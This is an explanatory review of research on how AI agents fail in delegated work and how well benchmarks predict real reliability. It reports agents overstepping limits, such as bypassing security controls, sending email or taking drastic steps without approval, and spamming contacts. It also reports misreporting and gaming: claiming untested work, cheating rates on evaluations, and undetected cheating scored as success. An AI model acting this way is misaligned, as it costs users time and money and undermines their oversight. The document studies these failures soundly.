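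The study excludes failures where the agent wasn't capable of doing the task. Mittal and colleagues would exclude a wrong deadline on the couple's flat if the agent had misunderstood the tax rules, but they would include a return that the agent filed without asking. They also exclude general complaints, outages and success stories. The figures therefore describe how agents behave during delegated work, and cover only part of what disappoints users.

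About 2.7% of the posts describe a failure, but this isn't a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters had delegated or how many failures they never wrote about. The share was about 4.4% in the forum for Claude users and 1.2% in the largest forum for people who run open models themselves. This doesn't show that Claude fails more often, because members of the second forum may delegate less or post more about other subjects.

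The classifier also missed some failures. In a check of 95 posts against human judgments, 95% of its labels were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures the human readers identified (both figures are averages across failure types). The classifier had already flagged most of these posts, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. The share about stopping and use of resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, or about 10 points over the period. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger jobs with more opportunities to waste time and money.

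That explanation fits the growth in the longest Claude Code turns that Anthropic found in its logs. But the forum figures are shares of complaints, so if fewer people complained about ignored instructions, the share of every other kind of complaint would rise even if agents got stuck no more often than before. The overall pattern could also change without any change in the agents if a larger share of the reports came from the two forums for locally run models, whose members were the most likely to report agents that ran on.

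Ignored instructions were also the most frequent problem in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied. An agent that keeps running without making progress may be harder to spot in such logs, because the user can stop it without explaining why. The same user might write several paragraphs about the problem on Reddit.

### What people recall when asked

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026 to estimate how many users had experienced each type of failure. All had delegated to agents, and most did so often. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research.

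The survey first asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read five realistic scenarios of about 150 words, each illustrating a different type of failure, and said whether they had experienced that type. With these prompts, participants reported experiencing the failure in 187 of 365 cases, and each of the 23 types was reported by at least one person.

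Social failures were the most familiar. Of the 17 people asked, 15 had experienced an agent deferring to the user against the evidence. Thirteen of 16 were familiar with excessive flattery or apology, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress. Only one of 14 had experienced an agent exposing private information.

How often people recalled a type of failure unaided did not predict how many recognised it from a scenario (rank correlation −0.06), and neither did how often it appeared in Reddit posts (0.03). A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the failures in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

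Mittal and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of unaided memory, but the question may also have contributed by asking for one instance. Someone who remembers both a deleted file and a flattering reply will probably describe the deleted file. People probably choose what to post on Reddit in a similar way.

The correlations are also imprecise. With only 23 failure types to compare, the true values could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.4. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so a result of 11 out of 17 could mean that anywhere from about 41% to 83% of similar users have experienced that failure. The survey also counted everyone who had ever experienced a failure, so someone whose agent flatters them every day counts the same as someone whose agent did it once. Reddit could therefore be a reasonable guide to how often failures happen, even though it doesn't predict how many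 people have experienced each one.

### Serious failures that are hard to notice

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the more serious failures were harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Examples include bypassing a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, and reporting work the agent hasn't done. Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity rating, 4.24 out of 5.

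These ratings are partly guesses, because participants had not experienced the failure in nearly half the cases. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious, and generally easier to notice, than people who hadn't. Fear of unfamiliar failures could therefore explain some of the correlation. But people can report only the failures they noticed. Five of 17 participants said an agent had bypassed a security control, and the same may have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowing.

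People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to keep delegating than those who had only imagined it, possibly because they had learned to deal with it. But the survey recruited current users, so it would have missed most people who had stopped delegating after a bad experience. The comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users has a similar problem.

A failure that users rate as minor can still waste a lot of their time. One participant discarded all the agent's changes and made the intended fix by hand, then rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. Another threw away an overbuilt change and rated the problem as not at all serious. A survey that measured only severity would record both failures as minor, even though the agent's work was useless in each case.

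Researchers have paid little attention to some of the failures users know best. Mittal and colleagues collected 214 signs of an active research community, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops, for the 23 types of failure. Only 20 of these dealt with agents that act for a user and are judged against that user's expectations. For agents that keep running without making progress, they found three papers on possible remedies and no benchmark. They may have missed some work, but failures like this could be common in practice and still have little effect on the scores people use to choose a model.

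### Regret over work that succeeded

An agent can also disappoint its user by doing exactly what the task required. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term "delegation regret" for one such case, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without their approval.

They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with made-up documents and a test email account. All of them knew chatbots well, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the average ratings.

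| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected a person to review it first. A test that checked only whether a suitable email had reached the professor would count the task as a success.

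The students were much less worried about the assignment, although submitting the wrong file could have lowered their grade. In that task the agent only recommended a file, so they could check it before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't explain why people want to be asked. They suggest it matters more whether an action is irreversible and visible to other people, but the email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't separate these causes.

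The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the loss of trust may have come from the email's quality, although most students considered it adequate or good. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the sessions lasted only about 45 minutes. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without a preview, and an agent that showed a draft first might have caused little regret.

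Some of the regret involved actions with no serious consequences. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder. They might have welcomed the file if the agent had mentioned it.

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct, a personal assistant he contacted through WhatsApp and connected to his Gmail account. It tracked flight prices, claimed missing airline points and helped him make an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor could produce within his budget. But Instinct also sent a reply to a company's PR representative while he was still working on it.

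The email did no particular harm, and Bhatia then told Instinct to always ask for permission. Clear rules of this kind also worked well in DelegationBench, but he thought of this one only after the agent had acted. He still had a very favourable view of Instinct overall, so asking him whether the agent was useful would give a different impression from asking whether it had ever acted without his approval.

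According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the software engineer Chris Boyd set up OpenClaw to send him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Boyd blamed badly made software. His experience shows the damage an agent can do with access to someone's messages, but one case that reached the news is not evidence of how often this happens.

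### The burden of checking

Users who can't rely on an agent to ask first, or to report its own work accurately, have to check what it does. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described "babysitting" most of an agent's actions and said this took several times longer than doing the job alone. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw users' accounts, one user made a rule about verifying claims because the agent had said a feature worked when nobody had tested it. Others learned only afterwards what the agent had spent.

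Experienced developers seem to treat checking an agent's output as a normal part of the work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, and found that developers planned before the agent started and validated all of its output. They considered agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. They generally enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control.

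Giving the agent enough information also takes work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers using Cursor. Some tried to hand over the whole task, while others split it into parts with the agent's help. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked the unwritten knowledge that comes from working on a project. Blake similarly found that a careless one-line request produced a plausible solution to a slightly different problem. He now spends time writing a detailed specification for each large feature before the agent starts.

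Some people decide that delegating to an agent isn't worth the effort. In the developer survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 51% did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Another 38% did the work themselves when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort. Agent logs usually don't record these decisions, and few people would post on a forum about a job they never delegated.

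Checking an agent's work can use up the time saved by delegating it. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and delegating it takes 10 minutes of instructions and 20 minutes of checking. The user saves half an hour if the agent succeeds, but loses half an hour if it fails and the user has to redo the job by hand, so delegation saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. If thorough checking takes 40 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than five times out of six.

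The user has to spend time checking even when the agent made no mistakes, because they can't know that without checking. They can quickly spot flattery or an unfinished job, but a false report about one of 15 files may take much longer to find.

Participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey described longer-term remedies for agent failures they had experienced. The most common was changing the agent's instructions, at 36%. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and to check its output by hand if it had misreported its work. New instructions and permissions can apply to every later job, but manual checking takes time on each one.

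People can delegate some of the checking too. Blake had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work before he looked at it, and believed that far fewer bugs reached him as a result. This saves time only if the second model catches mistakes that the user would otherwise have to find. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that model judges often accept patches that fail their tests, so a user who needs dependable code can't rely on a second model's approval alone.

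Users could also check an agent's work faster if it gave them better evidence. Mittal and colleagues note that current tools often leave users to piece together what happened from a long record of every action. They suggest arranging this record by the user's goals and adding screenshots or short replays. They haven't tested whether this would save time.

Users' own estimates also cannot establish how much time checking takes. A frustrated user may overestimate it, just as the developers in METR's first trial overestimated the time AI saved them. The Reddit user's claim that babysitting an agent took several times longer is good evidence of frustration, but only a timed comparison could show how much longer it took.

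## Measurements that could predict reliability in long collaboration

People have to choose a model before they know how it will handle their work, so a test helps them only if its scores predict results outside the test. How well they do so is called the test's predictive validity. To measure it, researchers could score several models, give each one to people who had no part in building the test, and check whether people with the higher-scoring models finished sooner or made fewer mistakes.

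Researchers should record their forecasts before the work starts, since a measure picked afterwards can match the results by luck. A new score should also add to what people already know. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) calls this incremental validity. A reliability test that ranked models exactly as the Epoch Capabilities Index does might forecast well, but it would be redundant.

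### Studies that compared scores with people's results

The most direct test so far is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 people in the UK tried to identify what might be wrong in everyday medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. Participants were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people with no assigned model, who used web search or whatever else they normally would.

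Bean and colleagues then checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did on each scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people scored below 20% on the scenario. The second test replaced the people with simulated patients. If simulated patients chose the right care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. How often simulated patients named the right conditions was unrelated to how often real people did.

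The models date from 2024, and three are too few to show whether exams rank models correctly. But the study suggests why the exam failed as a predictor. Exam questions always include the information a model needs, while in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left some of it out.

In programming, models with higher benchmark scores helped people work faster, but the size of the gain was hard to predict from the scores. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks with one of seven models or none. The larger of two CodeLlama chat models scored 19% higher on a coding benchmark than the smaller one, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were 8.3% faster. With about 25 to 35 people per group, both speed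 estimates are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

Users' preferences were no better a guide. Programmers accepted 15% of the code that GPT-3.5 suggested as they typed and 5% of the code that the larger CodeLlama model suggested, but the two models saved them similar amounts of time, 78 and 64 seconds per task.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI. The study compared their results with each model's release date and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) instead of a benchmark score. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the estimated reduction was 4.8%, which was not clearly different from zero.

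On office writing and analysis tasks, people with better models didn't produce better work. They averaged about 4.35 on a seven-point scale, whichever model they had. The models' own answers gained about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best model averaged over 6, so some people apparently made good drafts worse. In Merali's earlier experiment (2024) with 300 translators, however, more compute did raise the grades of the finished translations. The office tasks took only 26 minutes on average, and the models were plain chatbots with little access to tools, so the results may not apply to agents.

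### Forecasts of live experiments

Companies can test their forecasts on a larger scale, because they often try new versions of a product on randomly chosen users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares five of Microsoft's internal benchmarks with the results of 20 such experiments on the part of Copilot that suggests a programmer's next edit. None of the reported associations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

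Higher benchmark scores were also sometimes associated with worse outcomes. Versions with higher totals on one benchmark tended to have slightly more suggestions accepted but considerably more dismissed. The benchmark may have partly measured how often a model made suggestions.

Meta had more success with its AI assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would come back within six hours. They used it to score each new version's replies to the same 4,832 examples, then used results from earlier live experiments to convert the scores into predicted changes in engagement. Without changing the method, they tested its predictions against 113 later comparisons between versions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right and the share of real changes it detected,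 was 81.1%. It never predicted a rise when engagement significantly fell, or the reverse.

Most of the improvement came from the conversion step. Without it, the classifier's raw score had an F1 of 34.3% on the same comparisons and got the direction wrong 31 times. So an easily computed measure can forecast what real users do if someone first calibrates it against real users. The team computed the predictions before the results were known but chose its analysis afterward.

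But engagement is a poor measure of reliability. The couple with the tax papers might return within six hours because the agent was helpful, or because it put their childcare costs on the wrong line and they needed to correct it. None of these studies measured how well people's work turned out after hours of collaboration.

### Benchmarks mostly predict other benchmarks

Benchmarks that imitate paid work may not provide a forecast independent of the usual exams. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own, so the models that did well on them were largely those that did well on the other eight.

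Benchmark scores are so closely related that researchers can often predict a model's missing scores from its known ones. The method described in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) preserved 92.1% of the rankings between pairs of models, allowing a margin of five points. This could save a lot of testing, but it also means that a buyer will learn little from one more benchmark of the same kind.

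Fixing flawed benchmark questions may not make scores better at predicting performance on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models on four common-sense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks that require similar reasoning, such as working out what a speaker implies. The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks, and the revised versions did no better than the originals. The eight tasks were also small tests, so accurate predictions on all eight would still have shown only that scores on one kind of test predict scores on another.

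### How many models a comparison needs

Predictive validity is the relationship between scores and users' results across models, so a study of only a few models provides little evidence about it, even with thousands of participants. If researchers test six models and find a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the score might not predict users' results at all. The table gives the intervals for the same correlation with more models.

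| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

These figures are for models that are independent of each other, but successive versions of Claude Fable are not, so 16 models from three companies provide less evidence than 16 independent models would.

Almost any score will show a high correlation if the comparison includes models from both 2023 and 2026, because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Someone choosing between this month's three best models needs a score that separates those three, and a high correlation across three years of models doesn't show that a score can do that.

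### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has the most detailed proposal for what to measure besides average success. It divides its four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
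| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For consistency of results, the formula for each task is

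consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten has a consistency of 1 on every task. One that solves each task on four runs out of five has the same average score, but a consistency of only 0.36.

Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline requests from τ-bench that remained after the team excluded those with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

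Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording a request still noticeably affected some.

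The confidence results matter most to someone who has to check the work. In recent models, stated confidence matches the average success rate much better than before. But if an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, the match is perfect and its user still can't tell which results to check. To help the user decide, confidence has to be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. Recent models hadn't noticeably improved at this on GAIA, and some of the newest were worse than earlier ones.

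Part of the slow progress may come from the formulas. An agent that never solves a task has perfect consistency on it. A model that solves the task in three runs out of five has a consistency of only 0.04, although users would prefer it. Consistency can therefore fall as models begin to solve harder tasks, so it is best read alongside accuracy.

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. The Princeton team accepts this for an agent that never fails, but points out that current agents are far from that. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in brainstorming. The team suggests leaving out metrics that don't suit the job.

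The more serious limitation is that the metrics come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. They are promising candidates for predicting how well long collaborations go, but like any other score, they need to be compared with users' results.

### Guessing and cheating

Some habits that matter in delegated work, such as guessing, don't follow the general ranking of models. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that lets a model decline to answer. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

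In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at its maximum effort setting. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon guessed more often than Argon despite scoring nine points higher on the firm's general index. On an earlier version of the firm's results page, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of guessing, at 1%.

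A model that rarely guesses can still be of little use if it knows too little. A model that knows 67% of the answers and guesses on half the rest gets about 17% of all questions wrong. One that knows 40% and guesses on 4% of the rest gets only 2.4% wrong, but leaves more than half unanswered. The second model might still be better for the couple's tax file, because they can look up a missing purchase price but might never notice an invented one. This assumes that a model that guesses at trivia also guesses at purchase prices, which would need testing.

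Ranking models by how often they cheat gives a different order. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable cheated about five times as often. Astra had the lowest cheating rate of these five models but the highest guessing rate of the four models compared earlier, so a single trustworthiness score would hide an important difference.

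Measured cheating rates depend on what the evaluator counts as cheating and how much of it they detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another model to check each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. Undetected cheating is a particular problem for benchmarks because it can be scored as success.

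### The cost of showing that failures are rare

Someone who hands over work without checking it needs failures to be rare, and it takes many runs to show that they are. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^n chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. This chance falls below 5% at 299 runs, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the evaluator needs 473 runs in total.

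The table uses $50 per run, the amount the Center for AI Safety allowed most models for each project in the Remote Labor Index.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all successful | Cost at $50 per run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | $1,450 |
| Above 5% | 59 | $2,950 |
| Above 1% | 299 | $14,950 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 |

Even a very good agent could easily fail a test that requires 299 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing. If each run also takes eight hours of a person's time at $100 an hour, the 299 runs cost about $239,000.

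The runs also have to be independent. Five runs on each of 60 tasks make 300, but Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task usually give the same result. If they always did, those 300 runs would contain only as much information as 60 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% but not one above 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to surveys. Gong and colleagues asked heavy users of GitHub Copilot how a new version compared with the old one, and none of the 25 who replied thought it was worse. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, up to 11.3% of users might have thought the new version was worse.

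### A trial of long collaboration

A trial could measure reliability in long collaboration by having people work with models on the kind of jobs they would delegate. Suppose a research group recruits 320 people who regularly do such work and have no connection with the models' developers. It randomly assigns 20 people to each of 16 models, all run in the same scaffold. There are five jobs, each taking up to eight hours of active human time, and four people attempt each job with each model.

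One of the jobs might be the couple's tax file. The participant receives the folder, the mailboxes and the instruction to get everything ready for the accountant. A trained person plays the client, which avoids the problems with simulated users. She answers questions from a script and volunteers nothing else. After two hours she asks to see how the return would look if the couple filed separately, and after four hours she finds a receipt that contradicts an earlier figure. Every participant given this job faces the same changes, so differences between models don't come from some clients being more difficult.

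The group would record four outcomes:

- the participant's active time, as in METR's eight-hour pilot
- each intervention, and whether it corrected the agent, supplied a missing fact or passed on a change from the client
- the errors left at handover, which two experts count and weigh by cost without knowing which model the participant used
- the time that another professional spends on rework a week later, when they have to use the file

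Rework matters because an agent can look fast by leaving problems for others to fix. If people take four hours with one model and the accountant then needs three to repair the file, the total is seven hours. A model that takes five hours and leaves half an hour of repairs needs only five and a half, although it would look slower if timing stopped at handover. The group should report serious errors separately, since a model with a good average could still have missed a deadline on the flat. The Princeton team keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for much the same reason.

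Before the trial, the group would publish a forecast based on each measure it wanted to test, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, consistency over repeated runs, and the rates of guessing and cheating. It could then see which measures predicted the total hours and the serious errors, and whether any predicted them better than the index alone.

Paying 320 people $100 an hour for eight hours each would cost $256,000, not including grading, rework and model fees. That sample would be large enough to separate useful forecasts from useless ones. Suppose people's times on the same job typically vary by about 50%, and the models' true averages vary by about 20%. With 20 people per model, a true correlation of 0.8 would then be measured as about 0.7, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.89.

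The trial would be much weaker at comparing two particular models. With the same variation between people, detecting a 20% saving in time would take about 79 people per model, while detecting a difference as large as the 1.8-fold one in METR's pilot would take about 12. The trial also could not show that serious errors are rare. If 20 people worked with a given model and made no serious errors, the true rate of such errors with that model could still be as high as 14%.

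Some researchers would object to this emphasis on numbers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. That recommendation is meant for regulation and the design of safeguards, where people often need more than a single yes or no. Buyers, however, need to compare models. The record of interventions would serve both purposes, because it would also show how people discover an agent's mistakes and what they do next.

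### Cheaper substitutes

The trial costs too much to repeat for every new model, so its main use would be to find a cheaper test that gives similar results. The table compares the cost of 320 runs, again at $50 per automated run and $100 per hour of a person's time.

| Test | Cost of 320 runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated automated runs of fixed tasks | $16,000 | People, missing facts and changes of mind |
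| Automated runs with a simulated client | $16,000 | How real people explain, check and correct |
| Half-hour sessions with people | $16,000 | Errors that build up over hours, and rework |
| The full trial | $256,000 | The participants' own projects and clients |

Automated runs are the only realistic way to look for rare failures, because nobody needs to sit with the agent. Half-hour sessions with people cost the same here and would reveal many of the communication failures that Bean and colleagues found, but they leave little time for an early mistake to affect later work. I would start with automated runs where the requirements change partway through, and add short human sessions to see how people explain the job and whether they notice the agent's errors.

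A substitute test can forecast well if its results closely follow those of the full trial across models, even if it doesn't look realistic. Meta's classifier predicted the behaviour of users it had not observed. The full trial may also miss something, since participants have less at stake than a couple whose own money is involved.

### Models that change before the results arrive

The strongest practical objection to such a trial is that nobody would still be using the models it ranked by the time it finished. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its staff tasks in October and Fable 5.2 in November. A trial might take two months if all 320 people worked in the same few weeks, including a week's wait before the rework and time for grading.

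The ranking would be out of date by then, but the relationship between cheap tests and people's results might last longer. Meta's method kept working on experiments that ran after the team had frozen it. But a test can forecast well for one set of models and badly for the next. The classifier's raw score had an F1 of 75.8% in an earlier set of comparisons, close to the full method's 82.9%, and then fell to 34.3%.

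Changes in the scaffold can matter as much as changes in the model. Gong and colleagues kept one model fixed and stopped the editor from repeating suggestions the programmer had ignored. This cut dismissed suggestions by 22.4% without significantly changing the number accepted. Running a few of the 16 models in two scaffolds would therefore test whether the forecasts hold in both.

A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, but people learn to write differently for different models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a benchmark is guaranteed to rank two models the same way as a live experiment only if the way the models change people's prompts meets a certain condition. If a company can't justify assuming that condition, the paper recommends a live experiment.

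Running a smaller trial every few months would deal with these changes better than one large trial. Each round could include two models from the previous round, so researchers could tell whether better results came from the new models or from more skilled participants. Each round would also need some new, private jobs, because developers could train their models on the old ones. If a cheap test predicted the results of several rounds in a row, buyers would have good reason to use it to judge newly released models.

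## Trends over time and what they imply for forecasts

New models come out every few months, so the gap between benchmark scores and success at real work could close or widen quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, said that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job, and that it was unclear how their rapid gains related to real-world impact.

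There are two main views of what has happened since. Under the delay hypothesis, success at real work rises some months after benchmark scores do. Under the divergence hypothesis, it rises more slowly than benchmark scores, so the lag between them keeps growing.

### What delay and divergence predict

The two hypotheses can look alike at any one moment. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on benchmark tasks and four hours on real work, and both horizons grow tenfold each year. The real-work horizon then always trails the benchmark horizon by one year. After a year the horizons are 400 hours and 40 hours, so the difference between them has grown from 36 hours to 360, but the delay is still one year. Only a growing ratio between the horizons would support divergence.

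Practical benefits could lag behind benchmark scores simply because users need finished jobs. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement it finishes about 1% of jobs, at 80% it finishes 11%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. A test that gives partial credit would show most of this improvement before users noticed much. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than benchmark scores. Their staff have to fix any output that meets only 65% of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues expect models to meet every requirement on more and more tasks, and people to hand those tasks over then.

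Divergence could come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can tell which attempts succeeded. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and maths. Such training works less well when nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly, as when a researcher decides what to study next. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

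### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest results contain some evidence for each view. The update by Kinniment and colleagues, published on November 20, added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year. METR originally found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is slightly more than a threefold increase each year.

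The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while some assumptions about human times more than doubled the horizons. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, that might distort the doubling time too, but he couldn't test this. METR (2026) also said that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

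Longer tasks are expensive to add. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

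Models did worse on the tasks that need judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar test, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

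But models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is evidence against a strong version of divergence, in which judgment doesn't improve at all. It doesn't show whether judgment is improving as fast as coding, because nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

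### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how often agents finish tasks assigned by the companies' own employees. OpenAI did so in the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), and its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

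Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern". The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with the 46%, because a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail most of them, and employees' requests are often less well defined. A manager who read only the announcement would probably expect the system to succeed more often than it does.

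If 46% success on tasks of two to four hours means a 50% horizon of about three hours, OpenAI's internal horizon is about a thirteenth of the 40 hours reported for METR's suite. That puts it 13 or 14 months behind at METR's current doubling time. Some of this gap may come from how each organisation measures human time. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know theirs. If a newcomer would need four times as long, OpenAI's three-hour tasks would count as 12-hour tasks on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about six months.

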